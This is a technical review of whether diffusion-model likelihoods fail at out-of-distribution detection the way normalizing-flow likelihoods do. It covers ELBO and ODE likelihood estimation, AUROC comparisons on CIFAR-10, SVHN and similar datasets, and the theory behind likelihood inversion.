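# Diffusion models as out-of-distribution detectors, and whether their likelihoods fail as those of normalizing flows do

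## What out-of-distribution detection asks, and how a diffusion model assigns likelihoods

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike a machine-learning system's training data. Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are OOD. The task matters because classifiers usually assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. A network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal and vehicle will also put a picture of a house number into one of the ten, and may do so with high confidence.

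A generative model learns the distribution of a set of images well enough to produce new ones. Several families of these models also assign each image a likelihood, which is the probability density the model places at that image. In 2018 two research groups showed that likelihoods from the families then in use fail badly at identifying unfamiliar images, even though such images should receive low ones. Diffusion models, now a standard method of image generation, also assign likelihoods and are closely related mathematically to the models that failed.

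### The task and how researchers score it

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) describe how a density model is meant to screen a classifier's inputs. An engineer fits the density model to the classifier's training inputs, and the system then makes no prediction for any input whose density is too low, because the training data probably had too few examples in that region for the classifier to be reliable. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop.

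Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, distinguish ordinary uncertainty estimation from deciding whether an input should reach the predictor at all, and they argue for a detector that is independent of the predictor. They imagine a classifier that solves its task perfectly using only the first pixel. Its confidence would not depend on the rest of the image, so it would accept any input with the right first pixel. A density over the whole image avoids this problem, at least in principle.

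Choi and colleagues object to training a second classifier on examples of anomalies, because anomalies may be rare, as medical seizures are, or may come from an adversary who has not yet chosen them. This leads to the unsupervised form of the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) defines it as constructing a function that gives each input a number, the detection score, using knowledge of the ID distribution alone. In the notation "A vs B", A is the ID dataset and B is the OOD dataset.

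Most experiments draw A and B from a small set of public datasets. CIFAR-10 contains 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size and style in a hundred other classes, which makes it a hard OOD set for a CIFAR-10 model. SVHN contains 32×32 colour crops of house numbers from street photographs. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. FashionMNIST contains 28×28 greyscale images of clothing, and MNIST contains handwritten digits in the same format.

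The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector ranks a random OOD input as more unfamiliar than a random ID input, so it does not depend on the rejection threshold. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. A detector with an AUROC of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN ranks a random CIFAR-10 photograph as more familiar than a random SVHN house number only about 9% of the time. It separates the two datasets well but in the wrong direction. Reversing its sign would give 0.91, but a designer who has never seen SVHN cannot know to do this, and the reversal would ruin the detector on every pair of datasets that it had been ranking correctly.

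### Likelihoods in flows and autoregressive models

A normalizing flow is an invertible network $f$ that maps an image $\mathbf{x}$ to a point in a simple noise distribution $p_Z$, usually a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the exact likelihood:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \log p_Z(f(\mathbf{x})) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right|$$

The term with $p_Z$ depends on where the image lands in the noise distribution. The determinant term measures how much $f$ stretches the space around the image. If a small region of images expands to fill a large region of noise, the images in it must have a high density. Computing the determinant of a large matrix generally takes a lot of computation. Glow, the flow Kingma and Dhariwal published in 2018, reduces this computation with layers that scale and shift half of the values by amounts computed from the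 other half, so the log-determinant of such a layer is a sum of log scales.

An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN puts the $D$ pixel values of an image in a fixed order and predicts each from those before it. The likelihood is the product of the predictions, or in logarithms a sum:

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Papers usually report the negative log-likelihood (NLL) in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(\mathbf{x})$ divided by the number of dimensions $D$ (32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). A lower figure means the image is more likely under the model. The figure is also the average number of bits per pixel value that an ideal lossless compressor built on the model would need.

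### The 2018 result

For each of several datasets, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a Glow model small enough for a single GPU, then computed its likelihoods for images from other datasets. They expected the unfamiliar images to have lower likelihoods.

| Glow trained on | Evaluated on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test images | 3.464 |
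| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test images | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN, test images | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST, test images | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model encodes SVHN house numbers in about 1.08 fewer bits per dimension than its own test photographs, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. It therefore gives OOD data higher likelihood than ID data, which is called likelihood inversion. On SVHN, it also comes within a third of a bit per dimension of the model trained on SVHN. Histograms showed the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images cannot account for the averages.

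The same thing happened with a Glow trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN, and with one trained on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, and tested on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ImageNet model's likelihood gap was large for SVHN and modest for the two CIFAR sets. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE) also scored SVHN above CIFAR-10 when trained on CIFAR-10, and MNIST above FashionMNIST when trained on FashionMNIST. A VAE encodes an image into a compact code, decodes it again, and yields a lower bound on the likelihood.

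Stopping training early would not have helped, because Glow gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Nalisnick and colleagues also split Glow's likelihood into the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. The noise-distribution term was slightly lower for SVHN, as it should be, but the determinant term outweighed this difference. However, a version of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image also gave SVHN higher likelihoods, so the determinant cannot be the whole cause.

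Choi and colleagues found the inversion independently. Their CIFAR-10 Glow, trained with the default settings of a public code library, had an AUROC of 0.075 against SVHN with likelihood as the detection score. The same model reached 0.756 against CelebA, 0.938 against ImageNet images reduced to 32×32, and 1.0 against random noise, so likelihood fails only on particular kinds of OOD data. Other results from Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that it fails on simple images. Their CIFAR-10 Glow assigned a uniform grey image 0.589 bits per dimension, making it far more likely than any real photograph, and assigned random noise 15.773, making it much less likely.

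The failure is also asymmetric. A Glow trained on SVHN correctly gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihood, and a Glow trained on MNIST does the same for FashionMNIST. The VAEs of Choi and colleagues show the same asymmetry, with an AUROC of 0.423 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST and 1.0 on MNIST vs FashionMNIST. A study that reports only SVHN vs CIFAR-10 therefore gives little evidence about the harder reverse case. Most explanations start from the fact that the images given too much likelihood are relatively simple.

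### Noise, the denoiser and the score

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Its training begins with a fixed procedure, forward noising, that has nothing to learn. Take a clean image $\mathbf{x}_0$, choose a noise level $t$, and mix in Gaussian noise:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mathbf{x}_0 + \sigma_t\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\epsilon} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0}, \mathbf{I}), \qquad \sigma_t^2 = 1 - \bar\alpha_t$$

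The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the lowest noise level to nearly 0 at the highest, where almost nothing of the image remains. The denoising diffusion probabilistic model (DDPM), which Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced in its modern form in 2020, uses this scheme. Other diffusion models leave the image at full strength and add noise of increasing variance.

The network $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta$ receives the noisy image and the noise level, and training teaches it to predict the noise by minimising the squared error

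$$\mathbb{E}_{t,\,\mathbf{x}_0,\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}\left[\,\|\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t) - \boldsymbol{\epsilon}\|^2\,\right]$$

Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, since either can be computed from the other by subtraction, and the word "denoiser" covers both. No network can drive this error to zero, because many combinations of clean image and noise produce the same $\mathbf{x}_t$. The best guess under squared error is the average noise over those combinations, $\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\epsilon} \mid \mathbf{x}_t]$.

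That average turns out to carry information about probability density. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of noisy images at level $t$. Its score is the gradient $\nabla \log p_t(\mathbf{x}_t)$, the direction in which a small change to the noisy image raises its log-density fastest. For a single known clean image the noisy distribution is a Gaussian, and its score is $-\boldsymbol{\epsilon}/\sigma_t$. For a whole dataset, one differentiates under the integral over clean images, and the score comes out as the average of these single-image scores over the clean images that could have produced $\mathbf{x}_t$. Hence

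$$\nabla \log p_t(\mathbf{x}_t) = -\frac{\mathbb{E}[\boldsymbol{\epsilon} \mid \mathbf{x}_t]}{\sigma_t} \approx -\frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t)}{\sigma_t}$$

and a network that has learned only to predict noise has also learned the score at each noise level. Taking averages on both sides of the forward-noising formula and rearranging gives Tweedie's formula for the denoised image:

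$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}_0 \mid \mathbf{x}_t] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(\mathbf{x}_t + \sigma_t^2\,\nabla \log p_t(\mathbf{x}_t)\right)$$

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) interprets denoising, apart from the rescaling, as one step uphill on the log-density of noisy images, with step size $\sigma_t^2$. If the training set contained a single image, the step from any noisy input would end exactly at that image. With a real training set, the step ends at a weighted average of plausible clean images, and more of them are plausible when the noise is strong.

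The score also changes with the noise level. At low noise it reflects the fine structure of the data and can be complicated, as *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (2026) notes, while at high noise the distribution is close to a plain Gaussian. The training loss averages only over noisy versions of training images. At high noise these overlap with noisy versions of almost any image, but at low noise an out-of-distribution image falls in a region where the network was never trained.

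### The evidence lower bound

The denoiser yields a likelihood by two routes. The older one treats the diffusion model as a VAE with many layers, in which the encoder is the fixed noising procedure and only the decoder learns. As with any VAE, the exact likelihood would require an intractable integral over all the noisy intermediate images, and the model supplies an evidence lower bound (ELBO) in its place. *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) writes it as an upper bound on the NLL with three parts:

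$$-\log p(\mathbf{x}_0) \;\le\; L_{\text{prior}} + L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{diffusion}}$$

The prior loss measures how far the noisiest version of the image still is from pure noise. The reconstruction loss is the cost of turning the least noisy version into actual pixel values. The diffusion loss covers everything between, and it depends on the denoiser. With $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_\theta$ for the denoised image and $\text{SNR}(t) = \bar\alpha_t/\sigma_t^2$ for the signal-to-noise ratio, the derivation in *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) reduces it to

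$$L_{\text{diffusion}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}\left[\big(\text{SNR}(t-1) - \text{SNR}(t)\big)\,\|\mathbf{x}_0 - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t)\|^2\right]$$

A diffusion model computes an image's likelihood by adding noise to the image at every level, denoising it, and summing the squared errors with fixed weights. An image that the network denoises well receives a high likelihood. The sum does not directly measure whether the image resembles the training set.

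The likelihood gives the most weight to errors at low noise levels, where the subject of the picture is still clear and the remaining errors concern fine detail. *Perception Prioritized Training of Diffusion Models* (2022) gives the weight on the squared noise-prediction error at level $t$ as proportional to $\beta_t / \big((1-\beta_t)(1-\bar\alpha_t)\big)$, where $\beta_t$ is the variance of the noise that step $t$ adds. In the original DDPM's thousand-step schedule, this weight is about 1 at the lowest noise level and about 0.01 halfway up. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights in training because this produced better-looking samples, so a typical diffusion model is trained with a different weighting from the one its likelihood uses.

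The ELBO is a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and in practice researchers estimate this bound. Each term is an average over random noise, which they approximate by drawing noise samples. To save computation, they may evaluate only a random selection of noise levels.

### The probability-flow ODE

Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, opened the other route. They let the number of noising steps grow without limit, so that the forward process becomes a stochastic differential equation (SDE). At each instant the image moves by a deterministic drift $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x},t)$ and also receives a small random Gaussian kick, whose strength $g(t)$ depends only on the time. Every such process has a deterministic counterpart, the probability-flow ordinary differential equation (ODE):

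$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x},t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(t)^2\,\nabla \log p_t(\mathbf{x})$$

The ODE and the SDE give a population of images the same distribution $p_t$ at every time $t$, although a single image follows a smooth path under the ODE and a jagged, random one under the SDE. The only unknown in the ODE is the score, which the trained network estimates.

Write $\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta$ for the right-hand side with the network's score put in. Following an image from $t = 0$ to its noise endpoint $\mathbf{x}_T$ gives its log-likelihood:

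$$\log p(\mathbf{x}_0) = \log p_T(\mathbf{x}_T) + \int_0^T \nabla \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta(\mathbf{x}_t, t)\,dt$$

The divergence $\nabla \cdot \tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta$ measures how fast the flow spreads neighbouring points apart. The formula is the change-of-variables formula in the limit of infinitely many small steps. A step of length $h$ moves $\mathbf{x}$ to $\mathbf{x} + h\,\tilde{\mathbf{f}}_\theta$, the log-determinant of that step's Jacobian is approximately $h$ times the divergence, and the integral adds up the steps. Song and colleagues therefore describe the likelihood as exact. A diffusion model run through its ODE is a continuous normalizing flow, but training it does not require solving the ODE.

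Computing this exact quantity still requires approximation. For a CIFAR-10 image, the divergence is the sum of the diagonal of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix of derivatives, which takes too much computation to evaluate at every point on the path. The Skilling–Hutchinson method replaces it with an unbiased random estimate. It multiplies the matrix on both sides by a random vector whose entries have mean zero and variance one, and the expected result is the diagonal sum. A numerical solver then steps along the path. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021) report in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* that their solver typically needed about 550 network evaluations on CIFAR-10.

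The two routes measure slightly different things, because the random reverse process and the ODE define different probability models that share one network. The ELBO bounds the likelihood under the random model, which nobody can evaluate exactly, while the ODE formula gives the likelihood under the deterministic one. In 2021 Song and colleagues proved that the two models coincide if the network's output is the true score of some diffusion process that ends in the assumed noise distribution. A trained network meets that condition only approximately. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) calls this a serious concern for the ODE likelihood, because the usual training objective guarantees nothing about that likelihood when the score is inexact.

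The two likelihoods differ little on images from the dataset used for training. Across the twelve CIFAR-10 configurations in the 2021 paper, each evaluated with two treatments of the discrete pixel values, the bound exceeded the ODE figure by 0.09 to 0.13 bits per dimension. By comparison, Glow assigned SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 by 1.08 bits per dimension. The 2021 measurements don't show how far the two likelihoods diverge on OOD images, where the learned score is least reliable.

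Comparisons across papers need more care. In 2020, Song and colleagues used the ODE to obtain 3.28 bits per dimension for the same DDPM whose ELBO was 3.75. But the ELBO figure is for discrete pixel values, while the ODE figure is for pixel values with a little uniform noise added, so the looseness of the bound explains only part of the difference.

### Why the failure might carry over

A diffusion model is a normalizing flow by way of the ODE and a VAE by way of the ELBO, and both of those families failed at out-of-distribution detection in 2018. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) uses the first connection to apply a single analysis to flows and diffusion models. Diffusion models are also strong density models, so poor fit would not explain a failure. The best model in the 2021 paper reached 2.83 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10,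 where lower is better, compared with 2.92 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, and 3.35 for the full-size Glow. But better likelihoods on CIFAR-10 offer little protection, since Glow's inversion persisted throughout training while its fit improved.

The formulas alone do not determine whether diffusion models share the inversion, because which images receive a high likelihood depends on the learned function. A denoiser has a different architecture from Glow and usually trains on an objective that gives less weight to the low noise levels, on which the likelihood depends most. Changing that objective changes the likelihood. For one CIFAR-10 model in the 2021 paper, for example, restoring the likelihood weights and sampling noise levels more efficiently lowered the NLL from 3.16 to 2.95 bits per dimension but made sample quality somewhat worse. Such differences could conceivably prevent the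 inversion, but it is more reasonable to expect that diffusion models share it, because Glow, PixelCNN and the VAE also differ from one another in architecture and objective, and all three assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the photographs on which they had trained.

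## Direct measurements: how diffusion models rank SVHN and CIFAR-10

Diffusion models rank SVHN and CIFAR-10 the wrong way round, as normalizing flows do. In the most extensive published comparison, a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN house numbers higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs about as consistently as Glow does. Most other measurements show the same ordering. Two papers report much higher AUROCs for this pair, 0.545 and 0.941, but neither figure fits well with other results in the same paper.

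### The ELBO across twelve pairs of datasets

Heng and colleagues computed diffusion likelihoods as a baseline for their own detector. For CIFAR-10, they used the public checkpoint of Improved DDPM, Nichol and Dhariwal's 2021 refinement of the original DDPM. They trained the SVHN model themselves with the same hyperparameters. The detection score is the negative ELBO, which the default Improved DDPM code computes with 1,000 network evaluations per image. The table gives the AUROC for each pair of datasets. Textures contains photographs of surfaces and patterns.

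| Trained on | vs CIFAR-10 | vs SVHN | vs CelebA | vs CIFAR-100 | vs Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.091 | 0.574 | 0.521 | 0.609 |
| SVHN | 0.990 | – | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| CelebA | 0.814 | 0.105 | – | 0.786 | 0.809 |

The diffusion model's AUROC of 0.091 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is between the 0.075 of Choi and colleagues' Glow and the 0.095 of the autoregressive model in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), although the three kinds of model compute likelihoods quite differently.

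The choice of images does not explain the result. Heng and colleagues plotted the likelihoods of the two training sets and reported an AUROC with the plot, which is also 0.091. This comparison should favour CIFAR-10, because the model was trained on those images, and generative models usually give their training images slightly higher likelihoods than test images from the same source.

The CelebA model fails in the same way against SVHN, as Glow did in 2018. It does moderately well against the three photographic datasets, with AUROCs around 0.8, so its likelihood carries some information about unfamiliar images. The CIFAR-10 model is weaker, scoring only a little above chance against CelebA and Textures and almost at chance against CIFAR-100. Choi and colleagues' Glow model, also trained on CIFAR-10, did better against CelebA, with an AUROC of 0.756 compared with the diffusion model's 0.574,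 although the two papers may have prepared the CelebA images differently.

The asymmetry also appears in the older models. The diffusion model trained on SVHN detects all four other datasets almost perfectly. In *Likelihood Regret* (2020), a VAE trained on SVHN had an AUROC of 0.982 against CIFAR-10 but only 0.213 against images of a single colour. A model trained on house numbers therefore detects photographs, which are more complex, but fails to detect simpler images.

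Because of this asymmetry, the average over the twelve pairs, 0.689, is a poor summary. The four pairs with SVHN as the ID dataset average 0.991, and the other eight average 0.54.

### The direction under the ODE likelihood

The ELBO may be a looser bound for some images than for others. If it were much looser for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN, the model's actual likelihoods could rank the two datasets correctly while the ELBO ranked them in reverse. Computing likelihoods with the probability-flow ODE, which avoids the bound, is one way to check.

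Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, computed diffusion likelihoods with the ODE and found that a model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gives SVHN a lower NLL than CIFAR-10. They describe this as the same limitation that Nalisnick and colleagues found in flows. Their evidence is a plot of the two NLL distributions, which shows that SVHN's is lower but gives no AUROC to compare with 0.091. The diffusion-model histograms of Kamkari and colleagues also show the inversion.

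This makes a loose bound an unlikely cause. The ODE and ELBO results come from different networks, so they do not show whether the two likelihoods agree image by image.

### Sketches, renditions and rare photographs

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, tested whether a diffusion model's likelihood could identify regions where the training data are sparse, because they wanted to generate unusual images from those regions. They computed the NLL of 2,000 random images from the ImageNet validation set and compared it with two common measures of how densely other data surround each image. The NLL correlated poorly with both.

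All 2,000 images belong to the dataset the model was trained to imitate, so this is not a test of OOD detection. But it suggests that the problem extends beyond a few difficult pairs of datasets. Even among images from a single dataset, a high diffusion likelihood is a poor sign that an image is typical.

To test images that really are unlike ImageNet photographs, Sehwag and colleagues switched to DenseFlow, a normalizing flow with the best published likelihoods on ImageNet at the time. Their test sets included sketches, artistic renditions of ImageNet objects, and ImageNet-O, which contains photographs just outside the ImageNet distribution. They also scored images from generative models, including BigGAN, which does not compute likelihoods.

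| Images | NLL under DenseFlow |
|---|---|
| Real ImageNet photographs | 3.4 |
| Ordinary diffusion samples | 3.3 |
| BigGAN samples | 3.1 |
| ImageNet-O | 2.9 |
| Diffusion samples steered towards sparse regions | 2.8 |
| Renditions | 2.5 |
| Sketches | 1.2 |

The flow assigns every other group a higher likelihood than real photographs, and sketches the highest by a wide margin. Steering the diffusion model towards rare images also raised the likelihood of its samples under the flow, whereas a good measure of familiarity would have fallen. The diffusion model generated two of the image sets but scored none of them, so the result for sketches adds to the evidence against flows but is not direct evidence about diffusion likelihoods.

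### A figure close to chance

Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, report an AUROC of 0.545 for diffusion likelihood on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. They used denoisers trained with EDM, a later framework for diffusion models in which the network receives the noise strength instead of a step number. For each pair, they scored 500 ID and 500 OOD test images. They report likelihood results for nine of the pairs Heng and colleagues tested and for three other pairs with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset.

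| Trained on | vs CIFAR-10 | vs SVHN | vs CelebA | vs CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | – | 0.545 | 0.599 | 0.558 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.480 | 0.481 | 0.484 | – |
| SVHN | 0.635 | – | 0.636 | 0.660 |
| CelebA | 0.507 | 0.753 | – | 0.671 |

The two papers' AUROCs differ by 0.45, too much to be explained by chance variation in the choice of images. With 500 images on each side, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02.

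The results also disagree on other pairs. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the figure here is only 0.635, although likelihood works almost perfectly for the VAE in *Likelihood Regret* and for the diffusion model of Heng and colleagues. On CelebA vs SVHN it is 0.753, whereas Heng and colleagues found 0.105. Oddly, the CelebA model also separates faces from CIFAR-100 better than from CIFAR-10, by 0.16, although the two CIFAR sets contain the same kind of photograph.

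A very noisy likelihood estimate would explain some of this, because random error in each image's score makes the two distributions overlap more and pulls every AUROC towards 0.5. But random error cannot move an AUROC past 0.5, so it cannot turn 0.105 into 0.753. The models or the calculations must also differ in some other way.

Another row of results from Javid and colleagues suggests that the calculation may explain their AUROCs. They also tested a corrected score, input complexity, which subtracts an image's compressed size from its NLL. This correction changed none of their AUROCs by more than 0.02. In tests by Heng and colleagues, the same kind of correction raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.091 to 0.921. If subtracting the compressed size hardly alters the ranking, the NLL values must vary far more from image to image than the compressed sizes do. Noisy estimates or a mismatch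 of units between the two terms could produce that pattern.

A separate experiment in the same paper gives the strongest reason for caution. Javid and colleagues measured plain denoising error for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN at a range of noise levels, using the same family of denoisers, and found that SVHN has the lower error. They list this pair as one of the two most strongly inverted in their benchmark. An ELBO is largely a positively weighted sum of such errors, so an ELBO from these denoisers would probably be inverted too. However, the likelihood depends most on the lowest noise levels, where the errors might behave differently.

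It is also unclear whether the figure represents the ELBO or the ODE likelihood. Javid and colleagues say that for diffusion baselines they used official implementations where these existed and otherwise followed the original papers' settings, which could mean either. Their protocol comes from *EigenScore*, in which Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) plot the NLL for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and judge it unreliable for telling ID from OOD. An AUROC of either 0.545 or 0.091 would be consistent with that judgement.

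Someone choosing a detector would reject this one on either figure, because a score close to chance is as useless as an inverted one. The result of Heng and colleagues is better evidence on whether diffusion models fail as flows do, because their estimator is known, the checkpoint is public, and the pattern across dataset pairs agrees with what other researchers found in other families of models.

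### A figure of 0.941, and a possible reversed sign

Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, report that a DDPM trained on CIFAR-10 usually scores SVHN images as less likely than CIFAR-10 images. They trained the model for 100 epochs and scored 1,000 random test images from each dataset, passing 100 noisy copies of each image through the network at evenly spaced noise levels. With the full loss as the detection score, the AUROC was 0.941 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which they call surprisingly good, and 0.784 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST.

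Goodier and Campbell call this loss the ELBO, but it uses the absolute error in the predicted noise instead of the usual squared error. It also multiplies the error by a weight that rises steadily from 0.5 at the lowest noise level to 1.5 at the highest, whereas the likelihood's weights fall steeply as the noise increases. They chose the rising weights to reduce the influence of low noise levels, where they believed image complexity distorts the loss most.

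Reweighting alone is hard to accept as the explanation for the rise in AUROC from 0.09 to 0.94. In the paper's plot of average loss against noise level, the CIFAR-10 model has a higher loss on CIFAR-10 than on SVHN at all noise levels. According to the paper's discussion, SVHN has the lower loss whether it is the ID or the OOD dataset, although the difference is smaller when it is OOD. Because the ordering is the same at every noise level, the average loss will be higher on CIFAR-10 whatever positive weights are chosen.

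An AUROC of 0.941 would mean that a random SVHN image has a higher loss than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 94% of the time. Since CIFAR-10 has the higher average loss, this could be true only if a small minority of its photographs had extremely high losses, and Goodier and Campbell don't mention such a minority.

A reversed sign would reconcile the plot with the table. Correcting it would change the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.059, close to the 0.075 of Glow, the 0.091 of Improved DDPM and the 0.095 of the autoregressive model. The paper's definitions suggest how the reversal could have happened. Goodier and Campbell specify that their main proposal, a complexity-corrected ratio, should be low for OOD images. A loss should instead be high for them. If the evaluation treated low values as a sign of OOD data for both scores, it would give the correct AUROC for the ratio but one minus the correct AUROC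 for the full loss.

The same reversal would change the FashionMNIST vs MNIST figure from 0.784 to 0.216, which would also be an inversion in the direction Nalisnick and colleagues found for Glow. This suggests that the sign may be reversed, but confirming it would take a rerun or a check of how the original evaluation labelled its scores. Until then, the 0.941 is weak evidence that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 avoids the failure, because the loss curves from the same experiment contradict it.

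### What else could move the number

Even without mistakes, studies of the same two datasets could obtain different AUROCs because they make different choices when computing likelihoods.

One choice is between the ELBO and the ODE, which nearly agree on CIFAR-10 images but might not on SVHN. None of these studies computed both from one checkpoint on the same images, which would test this directly. The number of random samples per image also matters, since an estimate from only a few is less stable.

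For some pairs of datasets, the ranking can depend on how the noise levels are weighted. In Goodier and Campbell's FashionMNIST experiment, MNIST digits have the lower loss at low noise, but the clothing images the model was trained on have the lower loss at higher noise. The loss curves for CIFAR-10 and SVHN do not cross in their plot, so for that pair the weights should affect the size of the inversion more than its direction.

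The studies also used different networks. Heng and colleagues used a public Improved DDPM checkpoint, Javid and colleagues used EDM denoisers, and Goodier and Campbell trained their own model on absolute error. But the families of models that share the inversion differ much more than these networks do, so it would be surprising if changing the checkpoint alone removed the inversion.

Preprocessing can greatly change an AUROC when the images in the two datasets have different original sizes. Heng and colleagues showed this with their own detection score and a model that takes 64×64 images. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images blurred them, while shrinking the larger CelebA images did not, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA was 0.999. It fell to 0.502 when they first reduced the CelebA images to 32×32 and then enlarged both sets, so the detector had been responding to blur. CIFAR-10 and SVHN images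 are both originally 32×32, and the AUROC for that pair was the same under both procedures. Resizing is therefore a plausible reason for disagreements about CelebA but not for those about SVHN.

### Recent measurements and flow matching

Some later papers use likelihoods from diffusion models or their relatives without reporting the simple ranking. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) tests a diffusion likelihood bound against SVHN and finds significant gains in OOD detection. Its detection score for a single image, however, is a typicality test that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2019:

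$$\left|\,-\log p(\mathbf{x}) - H\,\right|$$

Here $H$ is the model's entropy, the average NLL of images drawn from the model. The test counts an image as OOD if its likelihood is far from the usual value in either direction. House numbers with unusually high likelihoods would therefore count as OOD, so a good AUROC on this test is compatible with an inversion.

Flow matching, a newer relative of diffusion, trains a network to predict the velocity of an ODE that carries noise to data. It yields a likelihood through the same divergence formula as the probability-flow ODE. There is little reason to expect this likelihood to avoid the failure seen in normalizing flows, but a published measurement on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN is hard to find. The nearest evidence is from network security. *FlowGuard* (2026) uses flow-matching likelihoods of network traffic to catch attackers who send synthetic queries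 to copy an intrusion detection system for energy networks. The synthetic queries have unusually low likelihoods, as one would want for detection. But *FlowGuard* warns that users must calibrate whether low or high likelihood marks an outlier for each model and type of data, and gives SVHN vs CIFAR-10 as an example of how the expected direction can be wrong.

The measurements show that a standard diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can assign higher likelihood to SVHN than to its own training data, under both the bound and the ODE. They cannot identify the cause, because the two datasets differ in many ways. SVHN's house numbers contain less fine detail than CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles and vary less in colour and composition, and any of these differences might raise the likelihood. Simplicity is the leading explanation, but testing it requires either an analysis of how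 the likelihood responds to simple images or experiments that change one image property at a time.

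## Theory: why simpler unfamiliar images can receive higher likelihood

An image's likelihood depends only on the ID distribution, but the best test for whether it is OOD also depends on where OOD images tend to lie. This mismatch explains part of the inversion, which could occur even in a model that matches the ID distribution exactly. The rest comes from how trained models spread small amounts of probability far from their training data.

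### The ratio an ideal detector would use

Suppose OOD images had a known density $p_{\text{out}}$, alongside the ID density $p_{\text{in}}$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem of statistical testing, then identifies the best possible detection score as the ratio

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(\mathbf{x})}{p_{\text{in}}(\mathbf{x})}$$

No other score catches more OOD images at any given rate of false alarms, so this ratio also has the highest possible AUROC. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) works out when $p_{\text{in}}$ alone gives the same ranking. The ratio must fall steadily as $p_{\text{in}}$ rises, so any two images with the same ID density must also have the same OOD density. Uniform OOD data meet this condition because the ratio is a constant divided by $p_{\text{in}}$. In pixel space,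 uniform data are images of coloured static, and random noise is one of the cases that likelihood detects perfectly.

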